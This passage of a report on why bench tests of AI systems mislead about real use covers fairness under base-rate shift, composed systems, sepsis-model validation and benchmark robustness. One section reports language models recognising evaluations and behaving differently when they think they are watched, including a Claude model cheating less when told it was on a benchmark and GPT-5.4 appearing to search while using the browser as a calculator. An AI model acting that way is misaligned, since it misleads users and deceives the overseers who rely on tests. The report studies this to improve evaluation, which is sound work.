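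Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove which fairness criteria still hold when each group's base rate can change independently. They assume that the model and its thresholds stay the same and that *P*(*X* | *Y*, *A*) is fixed. Within each group, then, fraudulent claimants fill in the form as fraudulent claimants did before, and likewise for honest claimants.

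The positive half of the result holds because a score depends only on the input and, in some models, the group. If the fraudulent claimants in a group produce the same distribution of inputs as before, and so do the honest ones, the same fraction of each will score above the threshold. Both error rates therefore stay the same in every group. A tool that satisfies "equalized odds", the criterion that true and false positive rates be equal across groups, will still satisfy it.

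The share flagged behaves differently. With *b* for the base rate:

share flagged = FPR + *b* × (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is 0.1 + 0.7*b*, so each ten-point change in a group's base rate moves its share of flags by seven points. The better a tool separates fraud from honesty, the larger TPR − FPR is and the more its flag rates drift. "Demographic parity", the criterion that the tool flag equal shares of each group, can hold both before and after a shift only if the tool is no better than chance or the shifts happen to balance:

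change in *b* for A × (TPR − FPR) for A = change in *b* for B × (TPR − FPR) for B

Here TPR − FPR is 0.7 in both groups, so the two base rates would have to move by the same number of points. Instead, one fell by 40 points and the other by 20.

Equal precision is also easily lost in use. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of fraud in the group multiplied by the ratio TPR/FPR, which is 8 in the example. Two groups with equal precision in testing will therefore keep it only if the shift multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor in both.

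Asiaee and Aryan checked the formulas on artificial data. As they changed the base rates, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. Because they built the data to satisfy their assumption, this checks the algebra but doesn't show how often real shifts take this form.

They also propose a fix for a deployer who must keep flag rates equal, perhaps because the law requires it. The deployer estimates the new base rates and sets a new threshold for each group. On the artificial data, this cut the gap in flag rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But it also raised the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15, so the deployer has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

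The assumption is open to doubt. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains why error rates in medicine can change with the base rate. Many conditions are matters of degree, and a test classifies everyone above a threshold as ill. If the whole population becomes healthier, fewer people are ill, and those who are ill tend to lie closer to the threshold, where the test misses more of them. In one of the paper's scenarios, the true positive rate and the true negative rate each vary by 30% as the base rate changes. A test developed on hospital patients will typically miss more cases and raise fewer false alarms when general practitioners use it for screening.

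Fraud also varies in severity. A publicity campaign might deter people who invent whole identities but not people who slightly misreport their earnings. The base rate would then fall, and the remaining fraud would be harder to detect. If this happened more in one group than another, equalized odds would fail as well.

### When the mix of inputs changes

A face-matching system is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of dark ones, whoever is in them. In use, 10% of group A's images are dark and 60% of group B's, perhaps because most people in group B work night shifts. The overall accuracies are:

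group A: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

group B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

A tester who gave both groups the same mix, with 10% dark images, would have measured 92.5% for both and reported no gap. That report would be correct about the model, which does equally well on equally lit faces, but people in group B would still get worse results in use.

The 12.5-point gap is the difference in how often the groups' images are dark (50 points) multiplied by the drop in accuracy on dark images (25 points). A weakness that is the same for everybody therefore becomes unfair when some people encounter the bad conditions more often. The deployer can reduce the difference in darkness by installing lamps, and the provider can reduce the drop in accuracy by making the model more robust. If accuracy on dark images rose to 85%, the gap would fall to 5 points, even if nobody had worked on fairness specifically.

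Conversely, a bench test can find a gap between groups that comes from the pictures, as Xiang and colleagues found with the detector whose accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Reporting accuracy separately for each condition guards against both mistakes if the conditions are narrow enough. If "dark" covers everything from dusk to near-blackness and group B's images are mostly near-black, the 70% figure will not hold for group B.

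### When everything changes at once

A new site often brings all three kinds of change. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model for recognising skin conditions when it was moved from clinics in two American states to patients in Colombia. They investigated why the largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 point to almost 13.

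They first drew a diagram of causes. A patient's age and sex influence which condition the patient has, and all of these influence the photographs. Then they tested each link for a difference between the sites:

1. They compared the patients. The Colombian ones were older, with a median age of 44 against 40.
2. They compared how common each condition was among patients of the same age and sex. Three of the 27 categories differed significantly. Older American women in the data had more eczema and psoriasis, for example, and older Colombian women more sun damage of the kind called actinic keratosis.
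3. They compared the photographs of patients with the same condition, age and sex. These differed too. Among older women with one type of benign growth, a typical American case had three pictures and a typical Colombian case five.

A fairness measure carries over only if at least one of these links is the same at both sites, and none was. Equal flag rates carry over only if each group's mix of inputs stays the same, and equalized odds only if that mix stays the same among people with the same correct answer. The test explained the failure but gave the team no simple correction. It also needed correct diagnoses for the Colombian patients, which a hospital considering such a model may not have.

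### Fair parts, unfair whole

Most systems have several parts, unlike the single model considered so far, and results on each part may not carry over to the whole system even if the inputs from outside don't shift. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gave the basic argument, using a strict definition of fairness. A decision process is fair for a given task if two people who are alike for that task have nearly the same chance of a good outcome. Formally, the difference between any two people's chances may not exceed the distance between them on a scale that suits the task.

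Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. A company advertises jobs, and a shop advertises household goods. Two people, Ana and Ben, visit the page.

1. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the company must bid for each with the same probability, say 0.5. It does, and is fair.
2. Ana is much likelier to buy household goods. The shop may therefore bid for her with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2. For the task of selling household goods, this is fair too.
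3. When both advertisers bid, the page shows the shop's advertisement, because the shop pays more.
4. Ana sees the job advertisement only if the company bids and the shop does not, which has probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1. For Ben it is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4.

Ben is four times as likely to see the job advertisement, although neither advertiser treated anyone unfairly. Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for ties does not remove the problem, because for any such rule and any two tasks on which people differ, some fair bidders produce an unfair result when combined. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser at random first and let only that one decide whether to bid. With even odds, Ana and Ben would each see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the page then shows fewer advertisements overall.

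Suppose the company notices that too few women see its job advertisement and raises its bids for women, while the shop bids most for new mothers. The company's higher bids then get the advertisement shown to more women without babies, until men and women see it equally often. It now passes the fairness test by sex, although new mothers still hardly see it. The company could not easily find this out, because it has no data on who is a parent and in some places may not lawfully collect any.

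Other systems combine several decisions about one person, as when a student applies to several colleges and needs at least one offer. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance at each college, while in another group half the students have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in. Each college admits 75% of both groups, but after two applications 93.75% of the first group have a place and only 87.5% of the second. Dwork and Ilvento treat this case as a warning about comparing group admission rates as much as about the colleges, because the second application narrowed the gap between any two students whose chances of getting a place had differed.

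A student may also need two things at once, such as an offer and financial aid. If half of each group gets an offer and half gets aid, the colleges and the aid office both look fair. But if the same students get both in the first group, and no student gets both in the second, half of the first group can attend and nobody in the second can.

Stages that each fail a fairness test can also combine into a system that passes it. If one stage passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the next passes 40% of those remaining from A and 60% of those remaining from B, each stage fails a test of equal rates, but the whole system passes 24% of both groups. Testing the parts therefore cannot show whether a system is fair until someone works out how the parts combine.

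These proofs show that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in practice. Some recent evidence comes from systems in which several language models discuss a case before deciding it. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) built 20 such systems, each from three models, to predict people's incomes or credit risk. It measured bias as the difference in accuracy between groups. In one system, no model had a bias above 0.115 on its own, but the system's bias exceeded 0.13. That is a small increase, and other combinations had low bias. More usefully, the study found that the models' individual biases were a poor guide to the system's bias. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) planted biased instructions in three chains of models and found shifts in the final decisions that the models' separate behaviour did not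 explain.

### PeopleLens

Components that are accurate separately can also be inaccurate together. PeopleLens is a pair of smart glasses that Microsoft developed for children born blind. It finds the people nearby, recognises those who have registered and plays their names from the direction where they are. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes a test of two PeopleLens models: a leading model for locating people in an image by their pose, which had strong benchmark results, and a face recogniser that had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. Together they recognised 10% of the people in a realistic dataset.

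Ordinary accumulation of errors cannot explain such a low figure. Two models that were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right in 81% of cases. The dataset included people who were not facing the camera, and a pose model can detect someone from behind, but a face recogniser cannot identify them. The second model therefore probably received kinds of images that face benchmarks seldom contain. Microsoft gives no result for the face recogniser alone on the same images, so the case does not separate the effect of joining the models from the effect of harder pictures. Either way, the system would fall equally short of what a buyer would expect from the benchmark scores alone.

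The wearer is also part of the system and affects which errors matter. When the glasses miss a face because the child's head points at someone's chest, they indicate where the face is, and the child looks up. Later frames correct a single wrong name. But the children were perplexed when they heard the names of people who had left. The team therefore counted false identifications that lasted three frames or more, and measured the time between a person coming into view and the child hearing the name. An accuracy score for either model would have given every error the same weight.

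### Why inputs alone cannot reveal the error rate

A deployer usually has plenty of live inputs but few correct answers, since answers cost money or arrive years later. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can, in general, work out live accuracy from bench results and unlabelled live inputs, even with perfect knowledge of the bench data and unlimited live inputs.

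The fraud tool shows why. Suppose it simply flags every claim whose address does not match other records. On the bench, half the claims were fraudulent and the tool flagged 45%. In use it flags 17%. Two explanations fit that figure exactly:

| | Fraud has become rarer | Mismatched addresses have become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed the same | How often fraudulent and honest claims have a mismatch | How often a mismatch means fraud |
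| Base rate in use | 10% | 30% |
| Precision in use | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 11% | 17% |

The deployer sees the same forms and flags in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether most flags are right. Garg and colleagues give a version with continuous inputs and show that any method that is correct under one explanation is wrong under the other. They also prove that, in general, live accuracy can be known for every possible classifier only when the assumptions determine *P*(*Y* | *X*) in use, and anyone who knows *P*(*Y* | *X*) already knows the best possible predictions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) establishes a similar limit for models that output a set of possible answers with a guarantee for each class.

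Even so, many methods for estimating a model's live error rate work well on familiar kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues proposed one that uses the model's confidence. If a model is wrong on 10% of labelled bench cases, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of all the bench cases fall below. If 18% of live cases then fall below that level, it estimates a live error rate of 18%. Across various image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

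More recent tools estimate other measures as well. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, observe that a model trained mostly on healthy tissue tends to be overconfident about healthy tissue and underconfident about rare lesions. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore adjusts confidence separately for each class, which lets it estimate true positive rates and precision. It cut estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

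MOVAL is mainly meant for changes in how a scanner or camera takes the picture. Blur and noise tend to lower a model's confidence along with its accuracy, so confidence helps to estimate accuracy in those cases. Both methods would fail if the rules changed, because the forms would look the same, the model's confidence would stay the same, and the estimated error rate would stay at 10% however many answers were now wrong.

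### What reweighting and bounds can do

The impossibility result does not make bench data useless, because a deployer often knows something about the shift. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the deployer can reweight the bench results, giving each case the weight

*P*(*X*) in use / *P*(*X*) on the bench

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 900 clear and 100 dark, while group B's images in the lighting example are 40% clear and 60% dark. To match group B, each clear image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and each dark image gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted accuracy is 80%, which is correct for group B. But the 100 dark images carry 60% of the total weight, and the whole set is only about as informative as 265 unweighted images. If the test set had no dark images, no weighting could correct the estimate.

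If only the base rate has changed, the formula for the share flagged can be turned round:

*b* = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Group A's flag rate of 17% gives a base rate of (0.17 − 0.1)/0.7 = 10%, and therefore a precision of 0.47. Asiaee and Aryan show that such estimates become exact as the data grow. In their simulations, about 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to bring the gap in flag rates under 0.05. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the live false positive rate were 0.12, the true base rate would be about 7% and precision 0.35, but the deployer would still report 10% and 0.47. The method also requires knowing each person's group, which DWP could not determine for most protected characteristics.

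Missing outcomes are another difficulty. A bank, for example, can observe repayment only among the people it lent to. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines a correction for these "selective labels" with one for a changed mix of inputs. On intensive-care records, its estimates followed the true error more closely than those from methods that made only one correction. The approach assumes that the recorded facts explain which cases have outcomes. If a loan officer turned people down for an unrecorded reason, such as their manner, the estimate could be wrong.

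A more cautious deployer can calculate a range of possible outcomes. Suppose a bank accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 720 of them repay. The 200 it rejected might all have repaid, or none, so the repayment rate across all applicants would have been between 72% and 92%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows such ranges by assuming that similar applicants behave similarly. The range is then wider for rejected applicants who are less like anyone the bank has accepted, so it is least informative about the people whom past decisions excluded most.

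Bounds can also account for uncertainty about the size of a shift. If the fraud tool's error rates hold and the base rate of fraud is between 5% and 20%, the tool's precision is between 0.30 and 0.67. That range may be too wide to support a decision.

All these corrections depend on knowing which kind of shift has occurred, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. A modest number of correct answers is often more useful than a correction. If investigators thoroughly checked 200 randomly chosen flags, they would know the precision to within about seven percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 0.47 from 0.89.

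### When decisions change the people the system later sees

The shifts in the examples so far came from outside the system, but a system can also cause one. If a navigation app sends every driver leaving a concert down the same country lane, the lane is no longer the fastest route. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mathematics of such cases. In its notation, *D*(*θ*) is the data that arise once a model *θ* is in use, and Risk(*θ*, *D*) is the model's average error on data *D*. A bench test measures Risk(*θ*, *D*₀), where *D*₀ is the data from before the launch. The error that matters in use is Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), but the tester cannot sample *D*(*θ*) before the launch.

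When a model changes the data it is used on, retraining on the new data may not solve the problem, because the retrained model changes the data again. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best one for the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such a model stable and point out that it need not be a good one. A different model might lead to fewer errors, but finding it requires knowing how people would respond to untried models.

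Low error is not the same as a good result for people. A school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate, and then helps them, hopes its predictions will turn out wrong. The more troubling case is when a model predicts accurately but its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who benefited most.

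In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months both before and after the model's launch. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months before the launch, with radiotherapy, and 20% survive after it, without radiotherapy. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a survivor above a non-survivor, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A monitoring team that judged the launch by AUC would call it a success, even though survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved.

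Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. There, a rise in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on the old policy and on whether the predicted outcome is desirable. They also prove that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct both before and after launch is useless for deciding treatment. For example, if 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived both before and after the hospital stopped treating them, stopping made no difference to their survival. Real hospitals have more varied patients and policies, so the exact theorems may not apply to them. Even so, accuracy alone can't show whether a model causes harm, because that also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

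Feedback can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to decide who may have ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model predicts that recipients of stem-cell transplants have less than a 10% chance of survival, the hospital stops offering them ECMO, and more of them die. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received ECMO.

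A fraud tool has the same problem if caseworkers examine only the claims it flags. Retraining then gives it more examples of the kinds of fraud it already finds. Besides keeping caseworkers open-minded, DWP's practice of mixing other requests in with the flagged ones could reduce this problem, because caseworkers then also decide claims that the model would have let through.

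## Tests on changed inputs and at new sites

Checking a sample of live cases shows how often a system is wrong, but only after launch. Before launch, a tester can reproduce some of the conditions of use. One method is to alter the inputs, for example by blurring pictures or rewording questions. If the data come from several hospitals, regions or years, the tester can also train the model on data from some of them and test it on data from the others. Finally, an organisation that had no part in building a product can run the finished version on its own records.

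### Altered inputs

Testing on artificially changed inputs takes little work because the tester usually knows the correct answer already. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after the tester blurs it, so nobody has to label it again. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the best-known test of this kind in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each to the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection. ResNet-50, a common classifier of the time, was right on 76% of the clean pictures and about 39% of the corrupted ones. Newer models lose much less accuracy on the corrupted pictures.

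The same method works on whole systems. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) corrupted the inputs of a driving system, an object tracker, a speech recogniser and a dialogue system, and performance fell significantly. They also measured each module's uncertainty and found that it was associated with errors in the final output for some modules but not others. When they let the systems reject doubtful inputs, performance on corrupted data improved by up to 38%. In use, however, somebody has to deal with the rejected cases. If most of them come from people who pass a camera in a dim corridor, those people will wait longer.

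A corruption test covers only the changes the tester thought of. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image models under 213 conditions. Models that performed well on artificially corrupted pictures often did no better than others on pictures that differed for natural reasons, such as coming from a new source. Blurring a photograph keeps the same person, pose and background, whereas photographs from a new camera in a new building differ in all three at once.

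### Humanity's First Exam

Language models can be tested by changing a question in ways that should make it no harder, much as image models can be tested by blurring a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. These changes may alter the correct answer but not the reasoning needed to reach it. One question has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

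The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The stricter one is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. If a model got *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The result is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that gets one of the 24 answers wrong therefore gets 96% on the usual score and 33% on the strict one.

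| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score. The strict score is usually more relevant to deployment. A deployer tests a task in a few wordings, sees that the model can do it, and then sends the model every request of that kind in whatever words customers choose. The deployer therefore needs to know how often a model that can do a task will keep doing it. The strict score is also relevant to an automated process with 16 steps, because every step must succeed.

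The two scores together show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster on a few questions. If the errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would make at least one error in 16 answers about 30% of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in only 7.6% of cases. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where asking again would not have helped. The models also tended to fail on the same variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions in that family had 11 wrong answers in total.

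As with the dark images, such a weakness becomes unfair if one group encounters it more often, for example because that group tends to make requests in the form that fails. Kelly and colleagues did not compare groups of users, so we do not know whether this happens.

Scores also depend on the model's settings. With less reasoning effort, which costs less, Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try score fell from 95.6% to 90.9% and its strict score from 80.5% to 63.1%. A deployer who buys the cheaper setting therefore can't rely on results for the expensive one.

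These numbers are not estimates of the failure rate in use. The team kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so the exam is harder than ordinary work, though 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. The exam also doesn't show that people would be more consistent, because nobody tested them on the variants. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, less than the best models did.

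### Data held back by hospital, region or year

Testers don't need to invent changes when data from several places already exist. *WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard collection, WILDS, which has ten datasets, each split by a difference that matters in practice.

One test at a new site used a model that decides whether small patches of lymph-node tissue contain a tumour. After training on slides from three hospitals, the model was right on 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the model had evidently learned to rely on some features specific to the hospitals it was trained on. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs with different random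 starting points, so a tester who trained the model only once could have reported a much smaller or larger drop.

Another dataset contains satellite images that a model classifies by land use. The model was trained on older images and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, where its average accuracy was 53%. Accuracy was lowest in Africa, at 32%, which a test divided only by year would not have shown.

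WILDS prompted researchers to look for more robust training methods. Simple methods that target a known cause of failure have worked well. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa and colleagues varied irrelevant features that differ between sites, such as stain colour, in the training data and improved on the best earlier results by 3 to 15 points on three datasets. Change over time has been harder to handle. In *Wild-Time* (2022), Yao, Choi and colleagues split five datasets by date and found that performance dropped by an average of 20% on data from after the training period, whichever method they used.

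A split of this kind can only include places that shared their data. Hospitals that take part in research probably keep better records than those that don't, and the benchmark's builders have cleaned the records and made the labels uniform. The drop in performance might be larger at a hospital with older scanners and no research staff. The benchmark also tests the model alone, without a pathologist who might see strange results on the first day and notice that the stain was the problem.

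### Whether fairness transfers between hospitals

Accuracy and fairness need separate tests at a new site, because one can transfer without the other. Schrouff and colleagues found that the fairness of one skin-condition model did not transfer.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined the question on a larger scale. The team trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one collection. The models differed in the finding they were trained to detect, the personal characteristic under study (age, race, sex, or race and sex together) and the method used to make them fair. A model counted as fair if it missed disease equally often in each group. The team then tested models on X-rays from other collections, six in all.

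Several of the methods shrank the gaps between groups on X-rays from the original collection, with little loss of accuracy. But the models that were fairest on those X-rays were often no longer the fairest on X-rays from elsewhere. A hospital that chose a product by its published fairness results could therefore have picked one that was less fair to its own patients than an alternative.

A likely reason is that models can infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. If a disease is more common among older patients at one hospital, a model can improve its guesses by estimating age. A developer can adjust the model until its errors balance across age groups, but that balance depends on how age and disease are related at that hospital. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal representations held the least information about such characteristics were often the fairest at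 new sites. A buyer could use that as a rough guide when no local data exist, although it does not guarantee that a model will be fair at a particular hospital.

Unfairness may carry over to new sites more readily than fairness does. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Across five collections worldwide, the models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and the problem was worse for people in more than one of these groups, such as Black women. A gap found at several sites is therefore a good reason to expect one at the next, but finding no gap at one hospital is weak evidence about another.

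These studies use records, and software extracted some of the labels they treat as correct from radiologists' reports. If radiologists at one hospital miss more disease in one group, a model that copies their mistakes will look fair there.

### The Epic sepsis model

External validation tests a finished product at a site that did not build it, whereas benchmarks test models that researchers trained for the purpose. It became famous in medicine through a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, sold the model, which gives hospital patients a regularly updated risk score. Hundreds of hospitals used it before any independent team had published a thorough test.

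In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues used the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

- The AUC was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83.
- At the threshold under study, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.
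- It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were right.

A doctor would have had to check about eight patients on the list to find one with sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would not have been on it.

Part of the drop from 0.76 or more to 0.63 comes from a change in the ground truth rather than a shift in inputs. Epic had developed the model on a definition of sepsis that relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. This distinction is important to a researcher who wants to know why the product failed, but it hardly matters to a hospital that wants to find patients who are ill by its own doctors' standards.

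Casey Ross reported in STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, 2022) that Epic then adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. By giving that advice, Epic in effect conceded that results from elsewhere were not enough.

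The antibiotics were a more serious problem than the first validation had shown. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) retested the original model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. When they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62, close to the earlier result. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had already recognised the illness, it fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance. The model's risk scores had reflected suspicions that doctors already held and that were evident in their orders.

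In any validation on old records, a model can score well by using traces of what staff did, even after its advice has stopped being useful. Such a validation also can't show what staff would have done with the alerts. A hospital might still benefit from a mediocre model if its alerts made tired staff look again, or be harmed by a good one if staff learned to ignore it.

### Models that recognise a test

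All these designs try to make the test resemble real use. With current language models, the test must also be hard for the model to distinguish from real use, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall an earlier case, the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars emitted less pollution under test than on the road. Engineers had written the cars' software to do this, but a language model can learn the signs of a test during training without anyone intending it.

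The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Most tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a mixture of conversations and asked it which were evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real users' conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

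This is a form of input shift, a change in the mix of inputs, because nearly every bench case carries signs of a test and few live cases do. Reweighting can't correct for that, just as it couldn't correct for a test set with no dark images. The problem affects fairness tests of chatbots, since a question in the style of BBQ is very easy to recognise as a test. A simple fraud classifier avoids it because it only receives the fields of a claim form.

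It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. The clearest recent sign of an effect comes from a small experiment by peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. It put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The experiment also told the models that they were being tested, which is different from leaving them to guess.

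*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a conflicting study by Knecht and colleagues (2026), in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both results may be right, for different models. Developers could find out which holds for their own products, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has published little on it. The company judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave almost no estimate of how the choices differed.

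A developer can at least check whether its tests look different from real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing how often a model's output mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. If the rate is much higher in the evaluations, the evaluations probably look contrived. A low rate is weaker evidence that they look realistic, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

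Another approach is to build the test from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their detector labelled these replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Counting the bad replies gives a forecast of how often the new model will produce them after launch. The team checked such forecasts against what happened, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

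When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a launch, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, because little did. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35. In these cases, the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something.

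The team could trace such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the inputs and the model were the same, any difference from its real record had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A realistic test therefore needs the right tools and settings around the model as well as real inputs. The replay also ends with the model's next reply, before the user has read it.

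## Controlled studies with people who use the system

Users may misread a chatbot's reply, ignore it or ask an unhelpful next question. To measure the effects of user behavior, researchers first test the system alone on a set of tasks. They then recruit people to do the same tasks, randomly assigning each person to work with or without the system.

Comparing the system alone with people using it shows how much performance drops in use, since the model and the tasks are the same. Comparing people who have the system with people who don't shows whether it helps them. Because participants are assigned to these two groups at random, the groups should be alike in other respects. A system can do much better than unaided people when tested alone and still not help the people who use it.

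### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant.

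The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer to the second question counted as right if it included at least one condition from these lists.

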